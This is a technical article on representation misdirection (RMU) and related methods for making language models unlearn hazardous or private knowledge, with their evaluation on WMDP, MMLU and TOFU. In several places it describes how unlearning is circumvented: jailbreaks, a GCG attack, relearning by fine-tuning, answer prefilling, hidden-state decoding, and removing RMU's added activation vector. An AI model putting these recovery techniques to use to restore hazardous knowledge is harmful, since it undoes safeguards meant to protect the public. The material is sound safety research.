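# Representation misdirection for unlearning: hidden knowledge, unreadable output and damaged reasoning

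## What unlearning is and how it is judged

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law prompted much of the early work, and researchers have since applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Representation misdirection is one family of unlearning methods. It scrambles a model's internal numbers whenever the unwanted subject comes up, rather than changing the model's answers directly. The best-known of these methods, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), came out in 2024 together with a test of hazardous knowledge, and researchers still compare new methods with RMU in 2026.

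### Why developers want knowledge out

RMU grew out of the concern, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), that a malicious user could get help from a language model with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Developers usually guard against this by training the model to refuse such requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place, and people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot provide it even when a jailbreak works.

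Privacy is another reason for unlearning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather chatbots did not answer questions about them. Copyright is also a reason. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their articles, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026).

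The cleanest remedy would be to remove the offending documents and retrain the model. Maini and colleagues call this expensive, Xu and colleagues say it is often infeasible, and a developer who keeps receiving removal requests would have to do it repeatedly. The developer would also have to find the documents. In a corpus of trillions of words, the same fact appears in places nobody has catalogued, and for a broad skill such as virology a complete list may not exist. Filtering the corpus before training helps only future models, and Li and colleagues point out that an adversary can restore the filtered content by fine-tuning, which is further training, usually short, on a much smaller set of texts.

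### One question on its way through a model

GPT-4 invented Carmen Montenegro, a writer of historical fiction, for Maini and colleagues' benchmark. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on facts about her and other invented authors, and now wants the model to forget her.

When asked what genre Montenegro writes in, the model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current vectors to compute a correction for each token and adds it to that token's vector. The running total for a token is its residual stream, and the token's vector at a given layer is its activation. As the vectors pass through the layers, the one at the end of the question gains information from "Montenegro" and "genre". After the last layer, the model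 converts that vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The program turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, and repeats the computation for the next one, producing "Historical" and then "Fiction".

The model computes its activations afresh for each prompt. Training changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine every layer's corrections. An unlearning method can therefore badly disrupt the activations on questions about Montenegro while leaving much of what the weights encode about her intact.

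To train the model the developer needs two collections of text. The forget set holds what should go, here the question-and-answer pairs about Montenegro. The retain set holds examples of what should stay, here the pairs about other authors. In the general form that Xu and colleagues give, most methods based on optimization minimize a weighted sum

$$\lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}},$$

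sometimes with an extra penalty for moving far from the original weights. Their main difference lies in the forget term. RMU's acts on activations; NPO and DPO, two methods that come from preference training, act on the probabilities of whole answers.

The forget and retain sets are much coarser for a hazardous subject. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They kept their test questions out of training because they wanted to remove a whole domain rather than a list of answers.

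### Deletion and suppression

Suppose the training works and the model no longer names Montenegro's genre. The knowledge may have been deleted, meaning that the weights no longer encode it, or suppressed, meaning that the weights still encode it but it does not reach the output.

The strict standard for unlearning training data is to match a fresh model trained on the full data $D$ without the forget set $F$. Because training involves chance, exact unlearning requires the unlearned weights to have the same distribution as the weights that retraining on $D \setminus F$ would produce. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", would reserve it for methods that aim at this retrained model. Making an answer less likely does not qualify, because the model may keep the fact in another wording, and a retrained model may still give the right answer some probability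 if the remaining data contain clues to it.

So an unlearned model should not necessarily score zero. Before Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on the invented authors, its answers scored 0.36 on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.98. Some of the 0.36 presumably comes from repeating the wording of the question. A model that scored far below 0.36 after unlearning would differ from one that was never trained on the authors.

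The strict standard works better for knowledge about Montenegro than for virology, where nobody can say exactly what belongs in $F$. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes an intermediate condition, in which unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the model but an attacker can recover part of it. In such cases it is better to treat deletion as a matter of degree, although the definition is all-or-nothing.

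A model's ordinary answers cannot show whether unlearning removed a fact or only hid it. To find out, an experimenter has to try something that could bring out the fact but could not teach it, and do the same to a control model that never learned the fact. For Montenegro, the experimenter might supply the opening words of the answer, fine-tune the model for a few steps on text about other people, or train a small decoder to read the activations. If the unlearned model then produces "Historical Fiction" much more often than the control does, the knowledge was still there. The control is needed because a genre is easy to guess.

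If both models do equally badly, the result is compatible with deletion, but a better intervention might still recover the knowledge. Throughout the field, a single well-controlled recovery establishes that knowledge was suppressed, while failed attempts only make deletion more plausible.

Such recoveries do occur. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that a model made to unlearn Maini and colleagues' invented authors would usually still supply an author's name once the prompt contained the start of the answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that a decoder could read sensitive content from the hidden states of unlearned models. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most of the 12 unlearning methods it tested on image classifiers had only suppressed what they were supposed to remove.

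Whether suppression is good enough depends on the attacker. Li and colleagues designed RMU for a company that serves its model over the internet and can apply unlearning as the last step before release. Outsiders then see tokens and logits but not the weights. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, defends suppression as the pragmatic choice, since true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters and is hard to guarantee even then. That seems fair, as long as nobody presents suppression as deletion. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating suppression and removal as interchangeable creates confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

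### The measuring tools

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the test that Li and colleagues published with RMU. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The questions deliberately avoid the most dangerous facts and cover their precursors, neighbours and components instead, on the theory that a model that lacks this related knowledge will also lack the dangerous facts. Some evidence supports this theory. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and one model's accuracy on them was close to its accuracy on the public set, both before and after unlearning.

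To score the model, a program gives it the question and the options, then compares its logits for the letters A, B, C and D. The letter with the largest logit counts as its answer, so the model does not write anything.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge that malicious use would need. This is a sensible inference for a model that has only gone through ordinary training, but a much weaker one for a model that has just been trained to do badly on the subject. Li and colleagues also concede that accuracy on questions cannot show whether the knowledge is fully gone.

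MMLU is used to measure how much unlearning damages a model's other knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it as a set of 15,908 questions on 57 subjects, which students collected from free sources such as practice papers for the United States medical licensing examination. These questions also have four options. Many evaluations put five solved examples before each question; Li and colleagues used none. Papers such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still use WMDP to measure forgetting and MMLU to measure what the model retains. An MMLU average hides damage confined to a few subjects. If all subjects count equally, a 30-point fall in virology alone lowers the average by about half a point.

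The Montenegro example comes from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, fine-tuned models on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors are fictional, no model can have learned about them earlier. The data set is also small enough that the experimenters could train a reference that WMDP lacks, a "retain model" fine-tuned on the remaining authors only.

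They compare the two models through a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question it takes a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and a set $W$ of wrong answers in the same format:

$$R = \frac{\text{average over } \hat a \in W \text{ of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for the length of the answers. If "Historical Fiction" has a corrected probability of 0.5 and wrong genres such as "Romance" average 0.05, the ratio is 0.1 and the model clearly favours the right answer. If unlearning lowers the right answer's probability to 0.05 as well, the ratio rises to 1 and the model no longer favours it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retain model. Its p-value is the "forget quality". A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

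None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried scored above the customary threshold of 0.05 at forgetting just two authors. Some did on larger forget sets, but the resulting models were unusable. The test is closer to the strict standard than a WMDP score is because it has a proper reference. However, it measures only output probabilities, so it may not detect a fact that an attacker could recover by fine-tuning.

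Free-text generation is the simplest test. The model writes an answer, and a person, another language model or a formula such as ROUGE evaluates it. Text is readable if it is fluent and coherent, whether or not it is correct. For example, "Montenegro writes romance" is readable but wrong. Maini and colleagues also print an unreadable answer about another invented author, Raven Marais, that begins "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running" and goes no further. ROUGE can give both kinds of failure a low score, so it is a poor measure of readability.

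Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2; at one in a thousand, it would be 1,000. Researchers can compute it on the answer the model was meant to forget, where a high value means that this particular wording has become unlikely. They can also have a second, intact model compute it on the unlearned model's output, as a rough check on fluency. The check fails on some broken text, such as output that keeps repeating "running", because each repetition soon becomes easy to predict and the perplexity is low.

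### What a score near 25% leaves open

The Montenegro question could be rewritten as a WMDP-style item with the options romance, historical fiction, science fiction and self-help. On a test made up of such items, a model with no knowledge of these authors would score about 25%. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, so would a model that can still correctly finish the sentence "Montenegro writes in the genre of" but, after unlearning, picks A whenever one of the authors comes up. A model whose next token would almost certainly have been "running" may also score about 25%, because the scoring program compares only the logits of the four answer letters, however low they are. A score far below 25% would be evidence of knowledge, since a model can hardly avoid the right answer so reliably without encoding which one it is.

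In real results, too, models with similar forgetting scores can differ widely in readability. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports WMDP results alongside readability ratings given by a language model. On the biology questions, RMU and a method called WGA have similar forgetting scores, 0.688 and 0.714. These scores appear to be one minus accuracy, which would make the two models' accuracies roughly 31% and 29%. The readability rating is 7.15 for RMU and 0.03 for WGA.

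A model that still does fairly well on multiple-choice questions after unlearning may not write readable text. Li and colleagues applied an older unlearning method, SCRUB, to the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

A low score also does not show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the biology questions from 69.8% to 32.9% and its MMLU score by only two points. But limited retraining then raised its accuracy on the unlearned material by about 27 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

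Reasoning is even harder to assess with these tests. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers, and each step of the trace depends on the ones before it. A test that records only a one-letter answer, without letting the model write a trace, doesn't test this process, so a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that it still works. An evaluation of an unlearned model therefore has to check separately whether the knowledge is gone, whether a person can read what the model writes, and whether its reasoning has survived.

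## How representation misdirection changes a model

RMU fine-tunes a model until every token of text on the unwanted subject has nearly the same activation at one chosen layer. The layers above it, which training doesn't change, then predict the next token from vectors that carry almost no information about the text. On other text, the training keeps activations close to their original values. The training objective doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are right or wrong.

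### The two-part loss

The developer starts with two copies of the model, freezes one as a reference and trains the other. For a given token, let $a$ be the activation at the chosen layer $\ell$ in the frozen copy and $a'$ the activation at the same layer in the copy being trained.

Before training begins, a program draws a random vector $u$ with as many entries as an activation has, and scales it to length 1. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, describe each entry as a draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. No entry can then be negative, so vectors drawn this way tend to point in similar directions. In thousands of dimensions, two of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions without this restriction would be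 almost perpendicular.

The developer multiplies $u$ by a number $c$, the steering coefficient, which sets the length of the target. The vector $cu$ is then the target for every token of every forget text throughout the run. The full loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert a'(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\lVert a'(x_r) - a(x_r)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the forget texts $x_f$ or the retain texts $x_r$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a vector's squared entries. The forget term pulls activations on forget text toward $cu$. The retain term starts at zero and grows when activations on retain text move away from their original values, so it pulls them back. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes this drift.

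At each step the program runs a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text through the model, computes the loss and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. To remove two subjects, Li and colleagues alternate between updates on biology and updates on cybersecurity. They compute the loss only at layer $\ell$ and update three layers, $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, which saves enough memory to make the method practical on a model with 34 billion parameters. In those layers they train only the MLPs, which process each token's vector separately, because they think MLPs encode a model's knowledge. They leave the attention parts, which move information between tokens, unchanged.

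The vector $u$ has to stay fixed throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this on Zephyr with RAd, a relative of RMU. With one random vector for the whole run, accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at each step, the method failed to unlearn. The proposed explanation is that successive updates push the activations in conflicting directions and undo one another, leaving them close to those of the original model.

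### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation had two entries instead of thousands. A token from the forget set has $a = (3, 1)$, the random unit vector is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is $cu = (6, 8)$. At the start $a' = a$, so the forget loss is $(3-6)^2 + (1-8)^2 = 9 + 49 = 58$. The forget term pushes $a'$ straight toward the target, in the direction $(3, 7)$. Halfway there, at $(4.5, 4.5)$, the loss has fallen to 14.5, a quarter of its initial value.

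Another forget token might start at $(-2, 4)$ and have the same target, $(6, 8)$. If training succeeded perfectly, the two tokens would have identical activations at layer $\ell$, whatever words they stood for.

If the activation of a token from the retain set has drifted by $(0.1, -0.1)$, the squared drift is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. The loss multiplies this by $\alpha$, which Li and colleagues set to 1200 for Zephyr, so the drift adds 24 to the loss. A drift of $(0.2, -0.2)$ would add 96, more than the forget token's initial loss of 58.

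Gradient descent can change these vectors only by changing the weights, which process both forget text and retain text. A change that moved every activation toward $(6, 8)$ would therefore incur a very large retain penalty. Training instead favours weights that add a large vector when the input has features that distinguish forget text from retain text.

This helps explain why the choice of retain set matters so much. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on general biology and on computing, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, whose content differs more from the forget set. Dang and colleagues tried the subject-specific texts with a variant of RMU and found it almost ineffective at most layers. At layers 6 and 10 it brought the biology score below 30%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 58.1% to about 30%. They also measured the overlap between the forget texts and these retain texts.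 For biology, about a fifth of the single words and 5.5% of the two-word sequences matched on average, and the overlap was larger for cybersecurity. If the two terms of the loss conflict on similar text, no small change to the weights can satisfy both.

### Settings

Li and colleagues tried layers ranging from the third layer to the last, and runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates. They chose fairly early layers for Zephyr, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B.

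| Model | Layer $\ell$ | Steering coefficient $c$ | Retain weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

The training runs are short. Dang and colleagues repeated the procedure on two graphics cards with 500 updates of four passages each, so the model processed about 2,000 forget passages of at most 768 tokens each.

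The settings do not transfer well between models or datasets. Zephyr and Mixtral have the same target layer, but their coefficients differ by a factor of 46. *REVS* (2024), which is about removing sensitive items such as email addresses from models, includes RMU as a baseline, adapted to act on a single sensitive token. On GPT-J-6B, RMU's coefficient was 1,000 for Social Security numbers and about 0.16 for email addresses, at the same layer. A developer who applies RMU to a new model or subject will probably have to search for $c$ and $\alpha$ again, and a poor result with borrowed settings is weak evidence against the method.

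### Why a random target works

The first release of Li and colleagues' paper described a method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), whose target was meant to represent ignorance and was not yet a random vector. For a keyword such as "bioterrorism", they ran the frozen model on the prompt "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and again with "expert" in place of "novice". They subtracted the expert activation from the novice activation, and trained the model to add a multiple of the difference to its activations on forget text.

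They then tested the ingredients separately and found that CUT worked because it made the activations longer, not because of the direction of this vector. A random vector of the same length performed just as well, so they dropped the prompts and renamed the method RMU. In their measurements on Yi-34B, the lengths of the activations on forget text rose sharply after around 200 updates, while those on ordinary biology and computing text stayed roughly the same, although the training did not use that text.

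The length of the added vector may matter because each layer in models like these rescales the incoming vector to a standard size before computing its correction. If training has added a vector of length 100 to an activation of length 5, the rescaling shrinks the original content to about a twentieth of its usual size. A vector in almost any direction has this effect if it is much longer than the original activation.

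RMU's target leaves out the original activation, which CUT's target included. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) returns to the earlier form in a variant that adds random noise to the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU's random direction as non-selective. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that the gradient of the squared distance in the forget term lies largely along the directions in which activations already vary most, and that changes along those directions are easy to reverse.

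### The original results

The following scores are from 2024. Each cell gives the score before and after RMU. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages, and GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench conversations.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
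| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

No earlier method that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr came close to matching representation misdirection. Of these, SCRUB lowered the biology score the most, but only to 43.8%. LLMU barely lowered it, to 59.5%, and reduced the MT-Bench score to 1.00.

The biology scores after RMU are near the guessing level of 25% but above it. With 1,273 questions, guessing would score within about 2.4 points of 25% in 95 of 100 trials, and Zephyr scored 6.2 points above 25%. The model may have retained some usable knowledge, or it may have favoured a letter that happens to be correct more often than the others.

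The chemistry questions serve as a rough control, because Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge. They were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. Zephyr scored 45.8% on these questions both before and after RMU, and Yi-34B's score fell by about three points, so RMU evidently did not make the models bad at every question about weapons.

Representation misdirection removed a good deal of harmless knowledge related to the target. On MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory, Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% and Yi-34B's from 57.2% to 22.3%. Yi-34B's score in computer security fell from 84% to 46%. College biology scores fell much less, by about five points in both models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method unlearns too much, although the MMLU averages in the table hardly show it.

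The same problem appeared when Li and colleagues applied RMU to ordinary school subjects, with textbooks as the forget set. Removing international and professional law from Zephyr lowered its score on those subjects from 56.7% to 27.8%, but its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did less damage to related knowledge. Scores on the forgotten subjects fell from 60.2% to 27.3%, while econometrics lost only about four points.

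The MT-Bench scores show that the unlearned models could still hold a general conversation. They show little about how the models answer questions on the forgotten subject, where the training disrupts the activations. Papers on newer methods also claim better scores than RMU's. For instance, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy for its own method, UUE, on Zephyr and the smaller model Phi-1.5B.

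### Why the model becomes less confident

Li and colleagues showed that RMU lowers test scores without explaining what the displaced activation does to the model's next token. Dang and colleagues supply a theory. They assume that unlearning has worked as intended, so that every token of a forget text has the activation

$$a' = c\,u + \epsilon$$

at layer $\ell$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\eta$ in each entry. Let $g$ be the combined effect of all later layers, and $W$ the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. Because $\epsilon$ is small, they replace $g$ near $cu$ with a straight-line approximation:

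$$\text{logits} = W g(cu + \epsilon) \approx W g(cu) + W J \epsilon .$$

The matrix $J$ records how much each entry of the output of $g$ changes when an entry of its input changes slightly. The first term on the right is the same for every forget prompt. The second is a linear function of normally distributed noise, so it is normally distributed too, and the logits follow

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(W g(cu),\; \eta\, W J J^{\top} W^{\top}\right).$$

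Under this assumption, a question about a virus and a question about a firewall produce the same logits apart from noise. The next token therefore depends little on the preceding words, including the user's question.

The formula alone does not imply low confidence, because the common term $W g(cu)$ might contain one very large logit, which would make the model confidently produce the same token in reply to everything. Dang and colleagues therefore add a hypothesis, based on earlier findings that neural networks tend to be less confident on inputs unlike their training data. The vector $cu$ is such an input for the later layers, since no ordinary text would have produced it.

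They tested the hypothesis on Zephyr with the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. For each question, the model wrote 30 tokens, always choosing the one with the highest logit, and they recorded that logit. In the original model, these values were widely spread. After RMU, they clustered in a roughly normal distribution with a lower peak. This fits the theory, but a lower maximum logit is an imperfect measure of confidence. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a model with logits of 10, 5 and 5 for three tokens is just as confident as one with logits of 5, 0 and 0. The result would be more convincing if the probabilities had also fallen.

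Dang and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that a larger $c$ could make the logits more random, because the variance of $cu$ grows with $c^2$. But the program draws $u$ only once, so $cu$ is constant within a given unlearned model, and the variance they calculate describes differences between training runs with different draws of $u$. They present this point cautiously and concede that the later layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

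The same assumption could explain why GCG, an automated jailbreak, failed. GCG adds a string of tokens to a prompt and repeatedly revises it, using gradients to estimate which substitutions would make a chosen answer more likely. Li and colleagues tried it with one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but had not extracted an answer from the RMU version after 2,500. If the activation is always close to $cu$, changing a token in the prompt has almost no effect on the output, so the gradients can't guide the substitutions. This explanation applies only to prompts that send the activations to $cu$, and there may be prompts that don't.

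### How the coefficient and the layer matter

Dang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr at layer 7 with several values of the coefficient $c$. Larger values lowered the WMDP score faster and further, but also caused a significant drop on MMLU. As $c$ rose from 1 to 10, the forget activations aligned more closely with $u$, and at $c = 5$ and $c = 10$ most cosine similarities were close to 1.

The two-number example shows why a longer target has this effect even when training stops before reaching it. The original activation $(3, 1)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with $u$. If training moves it halfway to the target, it ends at $(1.8, 0.9)$ with a similarity of 0.89 when $c = 1$, and at $(4.5, 4.5)$ with a similarity of 0.99 when $c = 10$.

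Dang and colleagues derive the relationship differently. They replace the later layers with the matrix $J$ and look for the coefficient that minimizes the difference between the output for $cu$ and the output for the average forget activation $h$. Leaving out the small error, the answer is

$$c = \frac{\lVert J h\rVert}{\lVert J u\rVert}\,\cos(Ju, Jh),$$

so a larger $c$ goes with closer alignment. If $J$ left vectors unchanged and $h$ were $(3, 1)$, this would give $c = 2.6$, the point on the line through $u$ that lies nearest to the activation. The derivation finds the coefficient that suits a given alignment, whereas a developer wants to know what alignment a given coefficient will produce. On that question, the measurements on Zephyr are better evidence than the formula.

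To study the choice of layer, they added a fixed amount of noise $\xi$ to the average forget activation and measured how much the output of later layers changed relative to its size:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lVert g(h + \xi) - g(h)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(h)\rVert^2}.$$

Noise sensitivity was lower in the deeper layers of Zephyr, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Dang and colleagues conclude that later layers need a larger $c$ than early layers to produce the same disruption.

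With $c$ kept at 6.5, RMU worked on Zephyr when applied to any layer from 3 to 10 and largely failed at layers 11 to 31. The lengths of the activations explain the difference. In the early layers, forget activations start shorter than 6.5 and grow toward that length during training, so the forget loss falls. In the middle and late layers, they are already longer than 6.5 and stay the same length throughout training, and the forget loss never converges.

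This is plausible because the norm of the residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer. The three trainable layers would have to cancel most of the earlier layers' contributions to reach a short target in a late layer, whereas in an early layer they only have to add a large vector.

### Adaptive RMU

If a target shorter than the activation causes the failure, the remedy is to make the target's length depend on the activation. Adaptive RMU, which Dang and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed coefficient with a multiple of the length that the forget activation has in the frozen model:

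$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\big\lVert a'(x_f) - \beta\,\lVert a(x_f)\rVert\,u\big\rVert^2 .$$

The retain term and the rest of the procedure stay the same. In the example, $(3, 1)$ has a length of about 3.16, so with $\beta = 5$ its target has a length of 15.8 and lies at about $(9.5, 12.6)$. A late-layer activation of $(30, 10)$ is ten times as long, and its target would be too, whereas RMU with $c = 10$ would set a target only about a third as long as the activation. All tokens still share the direction $u$, but their targets now differ in length. The program can compute the lengths once and store them, so the change adds negligible computation.

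The adaptive version still requires choosing $\beta$. Dang and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5 and 10, and report results for 5. They describe this version as easier to tune, since RMU requires a search over combinations of layer and coefficient, while a single $\beta$ can serve many layers. They also acknowledge that they have not fully solved how to set the coefficient.

At layer 7 of Zephyr, where RMU already works well, the gain is small:

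| Zephyr-7B, layer 7 | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

The adaptive version falls to the level of guessing on both subjects but loses a further 1.8 points on MMLU. The scores in the RMU row also roughly replicate those that Li and colleagues reported for the same model and settings.

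The difference is larger across layers. In layers 3 to 10, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by an average of 13.1 points more than RMU on biology and 3.6 points more on cybersecurity. In layers 11 to 31, it lowered accuracy by 15.6 and 9.6 points more. But the comparison kept RMU's coefficient at 6.5, the value Li and colleagues chose for layer 7, at every layer. A developer using layer 20 would presumably raise it, as Li and colleagues did for Yi-34B, where they used 300. The averages therefore show the advantage of scaling the target over leaving it fixed, and probably overstate Adaptive RMU's advantage over a well-tuned RMU.

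Dang and colleagues' results on other models only partly support their claim that Adaptive RMU makes unlearning effective at most layers. In Llama-3-8B, unlearning at layer 5 reduced biology accuracy from 71.2% to 28.2% and lowered the MMLU score by 2.3 points, but the biology score stayed above 50% at 16 of the 29 layers tested. In Mistral-7B, unlearning at layer 11 worked on both subjects but lowered the MMLU score from 58.7% to 35.1%. The smaller Yi-6B scored about 26% on biology after unlearning at layer 7 or layer 9, but 63.3% after unlearning at layer 8, just below its original 64.8%. A gradual decline in noise sensitivity from layer to layer does not predict such jumps.

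Researchers still use both RMU and Adaptive RMU as baselines, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). Dang and colleagues tested models of up to about 8 billion parameters and always updated three layers, so it is still uncertain how far their explanation extends to larger models or to training that changes more of the network.

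## Why the output becomes unreadable

When a question touches the forgotten subject, an RMU model writes incoherent fragments instead of refusing or giving a wrong answer in good English. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) asked the RMU version of Yi-34B a WMDP biology question. The reply began "The on; Hypothetical, on answer" and ended with the word "Answer" four times in a row. On an MMLU question about clustering algorithms, the same model explained the options in clear sentences and reached the same conclusion as the original Yi-34B.

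The words "hypothetical" and "answer" came from the prompt. If every activation had matched RMU's target exactly, the reply would not have depended on the question. The activations evidently still carry some information from the prompt, but not enough for the model to form a sentence.

### A flooded residual stream

The output becomes garbled because an RMU model adds a long vector to the residual stream when the text is about the forgotten subject. This vector is unrelated to the text's meaning, and it stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Every later layer therefore receives mostly irrelevant input, and the next token is almost arbitrary. The lower maximum logits that Dang and colleagues measured fit this account.

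In 2024 two researchers spent a few days informally examining the published RMU version of Zephyr. They compared its activations with the original model's at the last token of a handful of hazardous prompts. The activations diverged abruptly at the output of layer 7, where RMU had applied its target, and their length jumped there too. When the researchers removed the component RMU had added, most of the coherence returned. The unlearned model had answered one question about influenza with "The" and a series of line breaks. After the removal, it answered with a fluent but false sentence.

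The removal restored less of the knowledge, recovering about 71% of the accuracy lost to RMU on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions. Applied to the scores that Li and colleagues published for Zephyr, these percentages would give roughly 54% in biology, where the original model had 64%, and 35% in cybersecurity, where it had 44%. Much of what RMU seemed to have removed was therefore still in the weights, hidden by the irrelevant vector, but some of it did not return when the text became readable. The researchers suspected that training had redirected neurons that once helped to supply facts, so that they now produce the irrelevant vector. Removing the vector would not restore what those neurons used to contribute. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

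*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) compares RMU with the paper's own method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). Both methods gave Zephyr abnormal activations on forget text in the early layers. The lengths of the activations returned to normal in the middle layers with ELM but stayed abnormal through the last layer with RMU. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that this disruption of the late layers makes RMU's output less fluent. The comparison can't establish this, because the two methods differ in many other ways. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, because changing the added component restored coherence.

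### How one term affects the words after it

RMU's target applies to every token of a forget text, including "the", "of" and the commas. In Wikipedia text, the same tokens have to keep their normal activations. The trained model can therefore separate the two cases only by using attention to earlier tokens.

A virus name early in a prompt can distort the activations of the ordinary words that follow it. The words before it are unaffected, because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The reply comes after the whole prompt, so an unlearned term anywhere in the question can affect every token of the answer. The first garbled tokens the model writes then become part of the context for the next ones.

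If this reasoning is right, more text on the subject before a question should make the model's answers worse. Results in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) are consistent with this. The RMU version of Zephyr correctly answered 47% of safe biology questions on topics close to the forgotten ones. Its score fell to 26%, about the level of guessing, when solved WMDP questions preceded each safe question, and to 25% when the solved examples came from the safe set itself. The original model scored 98% without examples and 99% with either kind.

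### Harmless questions that contain a forgotten term

People also mention viruses and software flaws when their question is about something else. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* measures how well unlearned models cope with such questions. The experimenters took the MMLU test and replaced one wrong option in each question with a virus name that is frequent in WMDP's forget set. One anatomy question, for instance, asks what happens when a lesion compresses the facial nerve. Three options describe symptoms, and the fourth now reads "SARS-CoV-19". (The main text gives the term as SARS-CoV-2. No virus has the other name.)

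The right answer is still among the options, and one wrong option has become absurd, so the test should be slightly easier. For the original Zephyr it was, with a rise from 58.4% to 59.8%. All nine unlearned versions did worse:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the term | MMLU with the term, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
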